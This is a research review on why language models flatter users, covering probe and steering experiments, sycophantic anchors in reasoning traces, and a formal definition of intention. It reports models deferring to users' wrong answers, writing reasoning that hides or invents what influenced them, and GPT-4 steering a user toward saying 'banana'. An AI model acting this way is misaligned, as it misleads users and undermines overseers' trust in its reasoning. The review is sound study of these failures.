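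The researchers offer one argument that assumptions come before sycophancy in the causal chain. They also trained probes directly on sycophancy. Steering with these probes reduced sycophancy about as much as assumption steering did, but it cut a general measure of response quality by over 50%, compared with around 10% at worst for assumption steering. This might show that assumptions are the better place to intervene, but the direct probes might equally have picked up more unrelated material.

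In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce provide further evidence that models represent their users. They trained decoders to extract a model's picture of its user from its activations. The decoders were more successful than questioning the model directly, worked in new contexts, and predicted how the model would behave after targeted changes to its internals. Direct questions, including those about validation, may therefore miss part of what a model represents. Choi and colleagues call these representations beliefs, and give the example of a model that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. However, a model could infer that someone is paranoid without inferring that they would like to hear their fears confirmed.

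### The expectation gap

Cheng and colleagues attribute the models' tendency to assume that users need reassurance to training on conversations between people. To test whether people want something different from a machine than from a person, they had GPT-4o draft 48 pairs of questions, each pair about a single situation, and checked them by hand. One question in each pair sought reassurance, such as "Does this email sound okay? I'm worried I came off annoying." The other asked for an assessment, in this case a critique of the email's clarity and tone.

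One group of crowdworkers said what kind of support the person asking mainly wanted. Another group imagined asking an AI system the question and said what kind of support they would mainly expect from it. For the reassurance-seeking questions, 94% of answers in the first group were esteem or emotional support, compared with 58% in the second. For a sample of the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models' average scores for wanting validation were above 0.72 on both sets, which is closer to how people read the questions when nobody mentions AI. The models gave these scores even though a prompt that asked for them told the models they were AI assistants.

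This gap supports the view that the model flatters because it misreads the user, rather than to win favour. A model that has learned from human conversation treats the question about the email as a plea for comfort and provides comfort, as a friend would. It could do this without any interest in being liked. A chatbot trying to win favour would have reason to notice that people expect something different from it than from a friend, since reassurance may disappoint a person who came for an assessment.

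This support is limited, however, because ingratiators also misjudge people, and people who expect information from a chatbot may still be pleased by reassurance. Cheng and colleagues note that what people say they expect may differ from what they prefer. If raters reward comfort they did not expect, a model seeking approval would also learn to offer it. The study did not compare models with different training, so it cannot show that the assumption came from human conversation rather than approval training.

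The two groups also answered different questions. A person may want comfort without expecting a machine to provide it well, which could explain some of the gap. A further test avoided most of this problem by having annotators judge the same texts, labeled either as a "message" or as a "user message to an AI". Annotators again saw more demand for information and practical help when they thought the recipient was an AI. The direction of the result therefore seems sound, but its size is uncertain. And because 58% is still a majority, a model that assumed a need for reassurance on those questions would match people's expectations more often than not.

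### The same inference with a different reply

Correctly inferring what someone wants doesn't settle whether to give it to them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) show how much that second question matters. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about people using AI. Every copy read about the same tasks, but the documents gave the users different motives. In one set, people mostly wanted to help others, and in another, which the researchers call antisocial, they wanted to exploit them. The other two sets described legitimate self-advancement and simply getting a task done.

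The researchers then gave each copy 300 requests for advice, using prompts designed by Cheng and colleagues. The antisocial copy was more likely than the others to assume that users wanted validation and less likely to assume that they wanted an objective view. Yet it had the lowest scores of any model for emotional validation, indirectness and accepted framing, which suggests that those assumptions alone are not enough to produce sycophancy.

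The antisocial copy's descriptions of users suggest a reason it scored lowest for validation and framing. One person asked whether it would be wrong not to help their husband negotiate a discount on an engine repair. The original model described someone who felt unappreciated and wanted balance in the relationship, while the antisocial copy described someone using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage". Language about manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining an advantage appeared in 36% of the antisocial copy's descriptions and at most 8% of any other model's. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another open model, OLMo, antisocial training again gave the lowest scores on both measures.

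A model that assumes a user wants validation will therefore provide it only if the model is also disposed to give this user what they want. That disposition might be ordinary helpfulness or an interest in the user's approval. The evidence slightly favours helpfulness, since the antisocial copy gave less help with harmless requests than the original model and had a much weaker preference for tasks that benefited the user over a third party. But it also gave more help with malicious requests. Training on many unpleasant documents may simply have made its writing colder, which would by itself lower the validation score. And because the comparison is between models, the usual link between assuming that users want validation and providing it could still hold within the antisocial copy, with warmer replies for the people it judged most in need of validation.

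Simulated conversations also suggest that attention to a user's state of mind is not specific to flattery. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had language models play both the user and the assistant in 23,400 chats. Some assistants had sycophantic instructions to put the user's comfort first and go along with them, while others had prosocial instructions to encourage the user's independence and point them to people in their own lives. A classifier picked out messages in which the assistant described what the user thought, felt or wanted. Compared with neutral assistants, the sycophantic ones did this in 11.1 more messages out of every 100, and the prosocial ones in 6.1 more.

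The two styles differed more in how the assistants presented themselves. Sycophantic instructions raised the share of messages in which the assistant claimed thoughts or feelings of its own by 15.2 percentage points, and prosocial instructions lowered it by 8.6. This hints at ingratiation, which in Jones's sense requires someone for the other person to like. However, the prosocial instructions discouraged talk of the assistant's feelings, and the coding rules counted ordinary compliments such as "I think that's smart" as such claims. Yan and colleagues also told the assistants which style to use, so the study does not show what leads models to flatter unprompted.

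### Context that says nothing about the user

If sycophancy depends on what a model infers about its user, the model should flatter the user more when it learns more about them, but not when it learns nothing new. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 students, who asked an average of 90 questions each.

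The researchers adapted ten dilemmas from Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" They gave these to five models, either alone or after a student's conversation history. For comparison, they replaced the history with the same amount of unrelated machine-generated conversation about facts and writing tasks, which contained no information about the user. In another condition, they gave the models a short profile of the student, based on the student's conversations, and an instruction to personalise the reply. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

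The table covers the three models that became more agreeable even after unrelated conversations. It shows each model's share of sycophantic replies without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, under each condition.

| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversations | Student's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
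| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |

For GPT-4.1 Mini, unrelated text had as much effect as the student's own history, and for Gemini it had about three-quarters as much. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because that model produced nonsense after many of the long contexts and the researchers had to discard 55% of the unrelated contexts and 38% of the real ones. Still, a good part of the extra agreement in these models evidently came from having a long context, whatever it contained. Perhaps length weakens the influence of the training that normally keeps a model frank, which would involve no inference about the user.

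Jain and colleagues had two of the models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, describe each student's personality from the conversation history, and the students rated the descriptions for accuracy. The ratings had no significant association with how often a model took the student's side.

These findings are evidence against the idea that models became more agreeable because they knew the user better. Models could still have inferred the hoped-for answer from the dilemma itself, because "Was I wrong?" gives the same strong clue with or without a conversation history. Personality is also a poor proxy for what someone hopes to hear about a particular quarrel. With only 38 students, the study could easily have missed a modest association.

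The profiles had the largest effects, including a 33-point increase for Claude Sonnet 4, whose replies hardly changed after the full conversations. Since a profile cannot contain more about a student than the conversations it summarises, the difference must come from the profile's prominence or from the accompanying instruction to personalise. Jain and colleagues think the instruction may matter more than the information. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the conversations or the profiles.

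Political questions gave a different result. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views, without knowing which explanations had drawn on their conversations. On average, the conversation history made no significant difference. But it brought the explanations closer to a student's views when the model could infer those views correctly. The match was roughly a quarter to half a point closer when a student rated the model's account of their politics "very accurate" than when the model had declined to guess.

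This is the best evidence here of audience modelling in ordinary use, because the question revealed nothing about the student's politics and the answer still shifted toward them. It is not conclusive, because the same students rated both the model's account of their views and its explanations, and the analysis did not separate out students who gave generous ratings throughout.

The contrast between the two tasks makes sense if a model needs to know about a particular user only when users want different things. To match someone's politics, a model has to know what they are. Almost everyone who asks "Was I wrong?" would like to hear "no", so a model can give the welcome answer without knowing anything about the person. The same is true of the novelist's question, since nearly every writer who asks whether a draft is ready hopes that it is.

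## Whether the reasoning produces the agreement or justifies it afterwards

Step 2 of the argument, that the inference about the user causes the answer, can fail in two ways. The reasoning chatbot may have already been going to give praise before it wrote anything, in which case its remark about the novelist's hopes only justified the praise afterwards. Or the novelist's message may have caused the remark and the praise separately, as a cold can cause both a cough and a headache.

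Most experiments on this use questions with a known answer and a user who suggests a wrong one, so researchers can see exactly when a model switches to the user's answer. Whether a novel is good has no known answer, so the results apply to that question only with some caution.

### From the user's opinion to the answer

A model can adopt a user's opinion without writing any reasoning. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the prompt ends partway through the model's reply, just before its answer letter, so the model has to write that letter next. The researchers ran science questions with and without a user opinion that named a wrong answer, and kept the questions on which the opinion changed a correct answer. They then copied the activations at the prompt's last position from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the correct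 answer.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, copying activations began to help at around layer 12. For comparison, the researchers took a prompt with no opinion and swapped the letters on two of the options, so that the right answer moved from D to B, for example. Copying activations into that run had no effect until layer 17. The model therefore seems to take in the user's opinion at around layer 12, early enough to influence its choice of answer from layer 17 onward. When the researchers replaced the output of the four most influential attention heads with that from the run without an opinion, the model kept the user's wrong answer on only 13.5% of the questions.

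The model does more than copy the user's words. When the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of naming it, eight of the ten most influential attention heads were the same as before. But when the user only expressed doubt and asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten were the same, and some of the others appeared to suppress the model's first answer.

Most of these heads already carried opinions in the base model, before it was trained to act as an assistant. Seven of the ten strongest were the same in both versions of Llama. In the assistant version, the ten strongest had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, while the heads that select an answer hardly changed. This fits the earlier account that training amplifies an existing tendency, although the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

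An opinion might take the same direct route when there is a trace, with the written reasoning playing little part.

### A calculation written backwards

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written solutions to mathematics problems with some of the model's internal steps. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones. When it required the cosine of a large number, which the model cannot easily calculate, they sometimes differed. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number, though its text still read like an ordinary calculation.

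Without a hint on the same problem, the model guessed the answer but wrote that it had used a calculator, according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of the research. So it made up a calculation even when there was no suggestion to agree with. The hint changed the number that the invented steps led to. Anthropic describes the backwards argument as "designed to agree with the user", which suggests an aim, but the internal evidence shows only that the hinted answer came first and shaped the steps.

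The example shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, that some of its findings may be artefacts of the tools, and that a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours to analyse. Reasoning models can produce traces thousands of words long.

### Cutting a trace at one sentence

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon, 2026) instead examined the text of the trace, measuring how much each sentence changed the final answer. It used science exam questions, keeping only those a model got right in more than half of ten neutral attempts. In each conversation, the user spent four turns talking about the subject, often mentioning doubts or something personal, and then asked the question and suggested a wrong answer. The earlier turns were necessary because the suggestion alone rarely changed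 the models' answers.

To test a sentence, the researchers had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from the point just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. The importance of sentence $s_k$ is

$$\text{Imp}(s_k) = A(s_{1:k-1}) - A(s_{1:k})$$

where $s_{1:k}$ is the trace up to and including sentence $k$, and $A$ is the share of the 20 completions that reach the right answer. Suppose 16 of 20 completions are right when the model continues from before the sentence, and 5 of 20 when it continues from after it. The importance is then 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. The researchers call a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5, so this one qualifies. If 13 completions had still been right after the sentence, its importance would have been only 0.15. A sentence that raises accuracy by at least 0.5 is a correct reasoning anchor.

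Both sets of completions share everything before the sentence, including the user's message, so a large difference between them shows that writing the sentence mattered. A small difference is harder to interpret, because a model that continues from before the sentence can write much the same thing again. If it nearly always does, cutting the sentence will change little even if its content matters.

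In one example, a user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks which events occur at tectonic plate boundaries and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model's reasoning at first favours the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. Its fifth sentence mentions the destroyed village and states a leaning toward the user's answer. The log-odds of the right answer over the user's answer fall from +5.4 to −2.4. If these are natural logarithms, the odds go from about 220 to 1 in favour of the right answer to 11 to 1 against it.

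The model's remark about the user clearly affected its answer here and was not just a justification added afterwards. But the remark doesn't mention what the user would like to hear. In it, the model gives a family's loss as a reason for choosing one geological answer over another. The model may have chosen that answer to avoid contradicting someone who had mentioned a tragedy, or because it took the story as a clue to what the question was about.

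A strong anchor requires accuracy to fall by at least 0.5, so accuracy must have been at least 0.5 beforehand. In the model that Duszenko and colleagues examined most closely, 87% of the traces that ended in agreement contained a strong anchor. In most of these traces, therefore, the user's suggestion had not settled the answer in advance, because at some point the model would still have answered correctly at least half the time.

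### What the decisive sentences say

That model was a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, trained to reason using the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Its sycophantic anchors were most common between 5% and 15% of the way through the trace, or roughly the second to the sixth sentence in a trace of 40. The correct reasoning anchors were more evenly spread. The word "user" appeared ten times as often in sycophantic anchors as in correct ones, which contained more subject vocabulary, such as "circulatory".

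This seems to suggest that the model goes wrong when it shifts its attention from the question to the user. Yet across all four models in the study, a rule that used the word "user" to detect sycophantic anchors was right only 50% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The word can be ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in correct ones and still be rare in both. If 13% of sycophantic anchors and 1.3% of correct ones contained it, the rule would be right 56% of the time. Most anchors probably don't mention the user.

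The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 sort the sycophantic anchors into six types.

| Type | Share | What the sentence does |
|---|---|---|
| False rationalization | 41% | Builds a plausible but wrong argument |
| Deferred agreement | 22% | Treats the user's suggestion as a constraint on the answer |
| Confused capitulation | 18% | Expresses uncertainty, then settles on the wrong answer |
| Misapplied framework | 7% | Uses a real scientific concept incorrectly |
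| Helper role adoption | 6% | Puts validating the user ahead of being correct |
| Forced fit | 6% | Admits that the answer fits badly but chooses it anyway |

Only the 6% in the helper role openly resemble a chatbot that praises a novel because the writer wants encouragement. Deferred agreement also refers to what the user said, but treats it as if it were part of the question. The largest group reads as ordinary but faulty science. These sentences may conceal a wish to please, or the user's suggestion may have made a bad argument look good to the model. The wording doesn't show which, because either could produce the same false statement about plate boundaries.

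Duszenko and colleagues conclude that the model commits itself early and then continues in the same direction, but their figures suggest that it wavers more. They found 1,462 sycophantic anchors, but only about 140 of the 509 traces had any strong anchor, an average of about ten for each of those traces. The importance scores in a trace add up to the accuracy at the start minus the accuracy at the end, because the intermediate terms cancel, so their sum cannot be more than 1. A trace with ten drops of at least 0.5 must therefore have regained most of the lost accuracy along the way, as the model moved repeatedly toward the user's answer and back.

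These details come from 101 conversations that ended in agreement, all with one model and all written to put it under emotional pressure. The four models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems are thought to have, and every question was multiple choice.

### Whether reasoning reduces agreement or hides it

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* that asking models to reason before answering changes many of their answers. Few would change if the reasoning only justified a conclusion the model had already reached. They gave six models 3,096 questions with correct answers and 3,076 without, such as moral dilemmas, and asked for either the answer alone or step-by-step reasoning first. Some prompts included a suggestion from the user ("I think the answer might be...") and others included one from a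 Stanford professor.

The table shows how often a model switched to a suggested wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion.

| Model | User's suggestion, answer only | User's suggestion, with reasoning | Professor's suggestion, answer only | Professor's suggestion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5.45% | 1.33% | 21.78% | 11.63% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.29% | 8.19% | 83.89% | 20.67% |
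| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.54% | 25.07% | 50.70% | 18.43% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.08% | 23.92% | 77.25% | 44.18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.94% | 14.48% | 50.37% | 23.32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.08% | 17.23% | 15.99% | 25.09% |

Reasoning made five of the models less likely to follow either kind of suggestion, but it more than doubled the rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave in to users. Only o3-mini is a reasoning model, so it probably did some reasoning even when asked for just the answer, and the comparison may understate how much reasoning helped it.

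Models were usually more likely to agree with a suggestion attributed to a professor than with the user's own. This is hard to explain if models agree in order to please, because the professor isn't part of the conversation. Some of the agreement looks more like deference to a source that is likely to be right, which is often sensible. But a user who quotes a professor may also hope to hear that the professor is right.

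With or without reasoning, the models gave in more often on questions with no correct answer, such as those about the novel. When they followed a suggestion on these questions, their traces were mostly one-sided, giving the advantages of the suggested option and leaving out the drawbacks. This problem is harder to spot because each statement in the trace could be true. A trace about the novel might praise the setting and the central idea and never mention the forty pages in which nothing happens.

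On factual questions, the most common fault was inconsistency. The reasoning supported another answer, or none, and then ended abruptly with the suggested one. These traces give the clearest evidence that the written reasoning did not produce the answer. The user's opinion presumably influenced the answer more directly, perhaps through attention heads like those Chen and colleagues found. Less often, the traces contained miscalculations or invented facts that led to the suggested answer.

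Feng and colleagues call such justifications deceptive, but a bad argument is not necessarily dishonest. Models also make mistakes when nobody has suggested an answer, so showing that the suggestion caused a miscalculation requires knowing how often the same model makes the same mistake without it.

When a model resists a user's suggestion, its reasoning trace usually doesn't show this. Feng and colleagues studied cases where a model followed the suggestion when asked for the answer alone but not when it reasoned first. In most of those traces, the model neither rejected the suggestion nor spent extra effort arguing against it. The length, vocabulary, grammar and tone of the traces also hardly changed when the prompt contained a suggestion. It is therefore normal for a trace never to mention the user's view, whether or not that view had any effect.

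### A lean before the first word

Feng and colleagues also examined the internal activations of the three open models, and their results appear to conflict with those of Duszenko and colleagues. They converted the activations at each layer into one score for the answer the model gave without a suggestion and another for the suggested answer, then subtracted the second score from the first. When the prompt contained a suggestion, the suggested answer scored higher at the last layer before the model had written anything. An instruction to reason step by step reduced this difference, also before any reasoning appeared.

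Duszenko and colleagues, by contrast, report that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning. They used probes on the model's activations to distinguish sycophantic anchors from other sentences. The probes were right 55% to 68% of the time at the end of the prompt, depending on the model, and 73% to 78% of the time at the anchor itself. The researchers consider the lower figures close to chance and reject the idea that the prompt determines the outcome.

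Feng and colleagues compared prompts that contained a suggestion with prompts that did not, whereas every prompt in the study by Duszenko and colleagues contained one. A lean toward agreement that all of those prompts produced could not have helped the probes tell one trace from another. The suggestion can push every conversation toward agreement while the reasoning determines which conversations end there. The smallest model's figure, 68%, is far enough above chance to suggest that some prompts were more likely than others to end in agreement.

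A model's initial lean toward an answer is only a probability, so its reasoning can still change the outcome. Suppose that, after reading the prompt, a model would agree with the user in 60 of 100 possible traces. That number might fall to 30 if the model begins by checking the facts, or rise to 85 if it begins with the user's story. Feng and colleagues divided traces into ten parts and found movement in both directions. Some traces began by favouring the user's suggestion and ended with the model's original answer, while others did the opposite. Part of this pattern was inevitable, because the researchers grouped the traces by their final answers, and a trace that ends in agreement must lean toward it by the end. The starting points are more informative, and they show that models sometimes reason their way out of an initial lean toward the user's answer.

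In the novel example, step 2 can therefore be partly true. The chatbot might have been 70% likely to praise the draft after reading the message and 90% likely after writing that the user hoped for encouragement. The remark would then have contributed to the praise, though praise was already likely without it.

### Putting the correct reasoning back

Changing the text of a reasoning trace directly tests whether the answer depends on it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gave three reasoning models questions to which over 99% of their responses included a particular element. When the researchers inserted a hint into the trace that steered the model away from that element, the two Qwen models included it in fewer than 15% of responses, and DeepSeek-R1 included it in about 26% or 44%, depending on the type of hint. The text of a trace can therefore have a large effect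 on the answer. But the researchers wrote these hints themselves, and a sentence that a model produces on its own may matter less, since it often only expresses what the model was about to do anyway.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, avoided this problem by using each model's own reasoning. They asked five recent models questions about images, such as the time on a clock or whether a pathology slide shows a particular feature, and kept the questions that a model answered correctly. They then asked those again with a user asserting a wrong answer. When a model's answer agreed with the user, its reasoning nearly always had too. On average, the rates of sycophancy in the reasoning and in the answers differed by only 1.4 percentage points.

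To test whether the reasoning caused the model to give in, researchers took cases in which a model had given in to every kind of pressure they tried. They kept the user's assertion in the prompt, replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and asked only for a final answer. This corrected 79.2% of the wrong answers on mathematics problems with diagrams, but only 31.4% of those on pathology slides.

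The researchers conclude that the answer follows the reasoning when it takes several steps to work out. This is plausible, but correct reasoning usually ends with the correct answer, so the model might only have had to copy it. The pathology result is harder to dismiss, because in more than two-thirds of those cases the model sided with the user despite having its own correct reasoning in front of it. Questions about the slides need only a yes or a no, and the user's assertion seems able to determine the answer regardless of the reasoning. A verdict that a manuscript is ready for agents is also a short judgement that doesn't follow strictly from a series of steps. It may be closer to the pathology questions than to the mathematics, but nobody has run the same experiment on such verdicts.

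When the user applied pressure in the first message, a flat statement of the wrong answer changed 58% of the models' answers on average, compared with about 30% when the user presented it as a belief and about 24% when the user expressed strong confidence in it. If the models were agreeing to satisfy the user, they should have given in more readily to users who showed more attachment to their answer. They seem instead to have taken the flat statement as information. Flat statements still had the greatest effect when the messages were reworded, though the order of the weaker kinds of pressure became less clear.

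The first part of the reasoning to shift towards the user's view depended on the task. With the clocks, it was most often the description of the image, and a model that had read the time correctly now reported the hands in different positions. With questions about social stereotypes, it was more often a remark about what the user believed. Islam and colleagues treat these classifications as exploratory because their judges agreed less about them. The classifications still suggest that a user's opinion can affect a trace without appearing in it as an opinion. For the novel, the equivalent would be a trace that calls the stiff dialogue "restrained" and never mentions the writer's hopes.

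### How often models give in, and how often their traces admit it

The same study gives some of the most recent sycophancy rates for models that reason before answering. The table shows how often each model switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, averaged over the five kinds of pressure. The first column covers cases where the wrong answer was part of the original question, and the second covers cases where the user asserted it after the model had answered correctly.

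| Model | In the original question | After a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0% | 23.6% |

These rates are much higher than o3-mini's 1.33%, but the tests were very different. The five models answered only 46% to 67% of the image questions correctly even without pressure, and several are their makers' smaller models. Still, models trained to reason can be swayed by a user's opinion. The setting also matters a lot. When they had already given the right answer, Grok deferred to the user far less often, while Claude did so more often.

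When a user's opinion changes a model's answer, the trace often doesn't mention that influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to judge whether traces admitted the influence in such cases. They did so in 62.1% of cases for DeepSeek-R1, 45.6% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and 24.2% for Qwen3.5-27B. The Qwen model was able to report an influence, since it admitted 96.4% of those that came from hints in the grading code. Perhaps a model can easily turn a user's opinion into an argument about the subject, but can't easily present leaked code as a reason for its answer.

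The opinion may also remain active in the model when the trace doesn't mention it. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* reports that probes on a small Qwen model could consistently predict the hinted option from its activations at the end of the trace. This is only modest evidence, because by then the model is about to answer, often with the hinted option.

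Mehta (2026) goes further in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, arguing that models notice hints and deliberately avoid mentioning them. When models were told that a usually correct user believed a wrong answer, they chose that answer in 45.5% of trials and mentioned the hint in 43.6%. The two figures can't be combined into a rate of concealment, because the second includes trials in which the hint had no effect. A program counted the mentions by searching for words such as "believes" and "notice", which can appear for other reasons.

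The case for deliberate omission rests mainly on a follow-up question. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, models said yes in 99.4% of the main trials, although they had mentioned the hints in only 20.7%. But the follow-up came in the same conversation, so a model could presumably find the hint by rereading the original question. Its answer is therefore weak evidence of what it took into account the first time. Mehta acknowledges that models may have said yes just because somebody asked.

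Mehta also found that models told to look for hints and report them reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. A trace can therefore include influences that didn't exist, as well as omit real ones.

### Testing the remark about the novelist

When a model writes in its trace that the novelist hopes for encouragement, it has produced that inference, at least as text, and the text was available when it wrote the verdict. The experiments with inserted hints and restored reasoning show that such text can change an answer. They don't show whether it changed this verdict, but the method of Duszenko and colleagues could be adapted to test that.

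Researchers could have the chatbot finish its reply 20 times from just before the remark and 20 times from just after it, then count how many replies call the draft ready for agents. If 18 do so before the remark and 19 after it, the remark had no detectable effect, since a difference of one reply could easily be chance. If the count rises from 6 to 17, the remark raised the rate of praise by 55 percentage points. Because the model might write the same remark again when it starts from the earlier point, the researchers should also try replacing the remark, perhaps with a sentence saying that the writer has had plenty of compliments and wants to know what an agent would object to. If the chatbot then becomes frank, its verdict depends on what it has written about the user's wishes. If it still calls the draft gripping, something else is producing the praise, such as the words "my novel".

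A trace with no remark about the writer would not rule out an inference either, because the model could have made one without writing it down, as the low rates of admission suggest. Researchers would have to examine the activations to find it. Even a clear result from the replacement test would not establish the chatbot's purpose, because the misreading chatbot and the ingratiating one would both praise the book less often if the trace included a statement that the writer wanted criticism.

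## When pleasing a user counts as intended

The misreading chatbot praises the weak novel to comfort the writer, while the ingratiating chatbot praises it to win the writer's approval. If an honest answer would win the same approval, the ingratiating chatbot would have no reason to flatter, but the misreading chatbot would still have one because it thinks the writer needs comfort. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds a definition of intention on this difference.

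### Guaranteeing the outcome another way

On their definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to have the same outcome. In their simplest example, a woman waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

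The definition separates aims from side effects, even foreseen ones. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage standing if the insurer were certain to pay anyway. But he would still light the fire if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it. The definition also counts means as intended. For example, a robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

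Whether an outcome is intended depends on what the agent believes its actions will cause. Ward and colleagues use a well-known philosophical example in which a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him in this way.

Now suppose that a chatbot chooses its reply $a$ to the novelist by the value

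$$V(a) = P(\text{approval} \mid a) + 0.4\,h(a)$$

where $h$ is 1 for a frank reply and 0 for praise. Praise wins approval with a chance of 0.9 and frankness with a chance of 0.3. Praise therefore scores 0.9 and frankness 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the chatbot praises the draft. If frankness were guaranteed the same 0.9 chance of approval, it would score 1.3. The chatbot would switch, so it intended to win approval.

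The praise also leads the writer to send the chapters to agents, who reject them. The chatbot doesn't intend the rejections, even if it foresees them, because if the writer were certain to send the chapters out anyway, frankness would still score only 0.7 and the chatbot would still praise the draft. But if praise wins approval by making the writer think the draft is good, the chatbot does intend that false belief as a means, like the coffee beans, because it would have no need to praise a writer who was going to believe this anyway.

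Without the 0.4 for honesty, frankness would only tie with praise at 0.9 under the guarantee. The chatbot would still intend approval by the definition, because frankness would be just as good as praise, but it would have no reason to change its reply. A system whose only goal is approval could therefore keep flattering after the guarantee, and an observer could mistake its deliberate flattery for a habit.

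### Several reasons at once

The simple definition can miss an aim when an agent has several. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single aim would be enough to make her give. If one were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she might still give for the others. Ward and colleagues therefore apply the test to sets of outcomes. An agent intends an outcome if it belongs to a set that passes the test and would fail it if any outcome were removed. Alice also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend this, because the set passes the test without it.

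The same could happen with the novelist. Suppose the chatbot also gains 0.4 if the conversation continues, which happens only if it praises the draft, and honesty is now worth just 0.2. Praise then scores 1.3 and frankness 0.5. Guaranteeing only approval raises frankness to 1.1, and guaranteeing only the continued conversation raises it to 0.9, so the chatbot still praises the draft in both cases. Guaranteeing both raises frankness to 1.5, and the chatbot switches to being frank. It intends both outcomes, but an experimenter who guaranteed only approval would wrongly conclude that approval was not among its reasons.

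When outcomes depend on chance, a further refinement excludes those that would have happened anyway. In the original example, praise pleases 90 writers out of 100 and frankness pleases 30. If those 30 would like either reply, a chatbot that gives praise intends only the approval of the other 60, whom frankness wouldn't please. For the same reason, a video app that recommends addictive programmes doesn't intend the viewing time it gets from someone who has fallen asleep in front of it. An earlier definition, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, had the odd result that an agent could intend something it couldn't influence.

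The full condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{Y_{\pi \mid W}}\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the rule the agent follows, $\hat{\pi}$ is another rule it could have followed and $U$ is the total value it receives. The subscript means that the outcomes $Y$ are held, in the situations $W$, to what they would have been under $\pi$. Neither $Y$ nor $W$ may include anything unnecessary. In the example, securing the approval of any 20 of the 60 writers is enough, since it raises frankness to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, level with praise.

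### From reward to aim in trained systems

Because nobody can find a formula for $V$ by examining a chatbot, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, in which an observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree under two conditions, which no real chatbot quite meets: the system always makes the best choice, whatever the observer fixes, and it prefers its usual action only when that action is strictly better.

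The clearest application is to the video game CoinRun, in which a program earns a reward for reaching a coin. In one experiment, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When researchers later put it directly in front of the program, the program ignored it and ran to the end as before. Getting the coin was therefore not enough of a reason, on its own, for what the program did. A second program, trained for the same reward but with coins in many places, learned to pursue the coin wherever it was.

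High ratings for warm replies could likewise have taught a chatbot to seek approval, or only the equivalent of running to the right.

Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, in single exchanges meant as demonstrations. They told it that its goal was to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, it stopped hinting and agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the question mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting, which shows that naming just any fruit was not enough to change its behaviour. In another version, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first.

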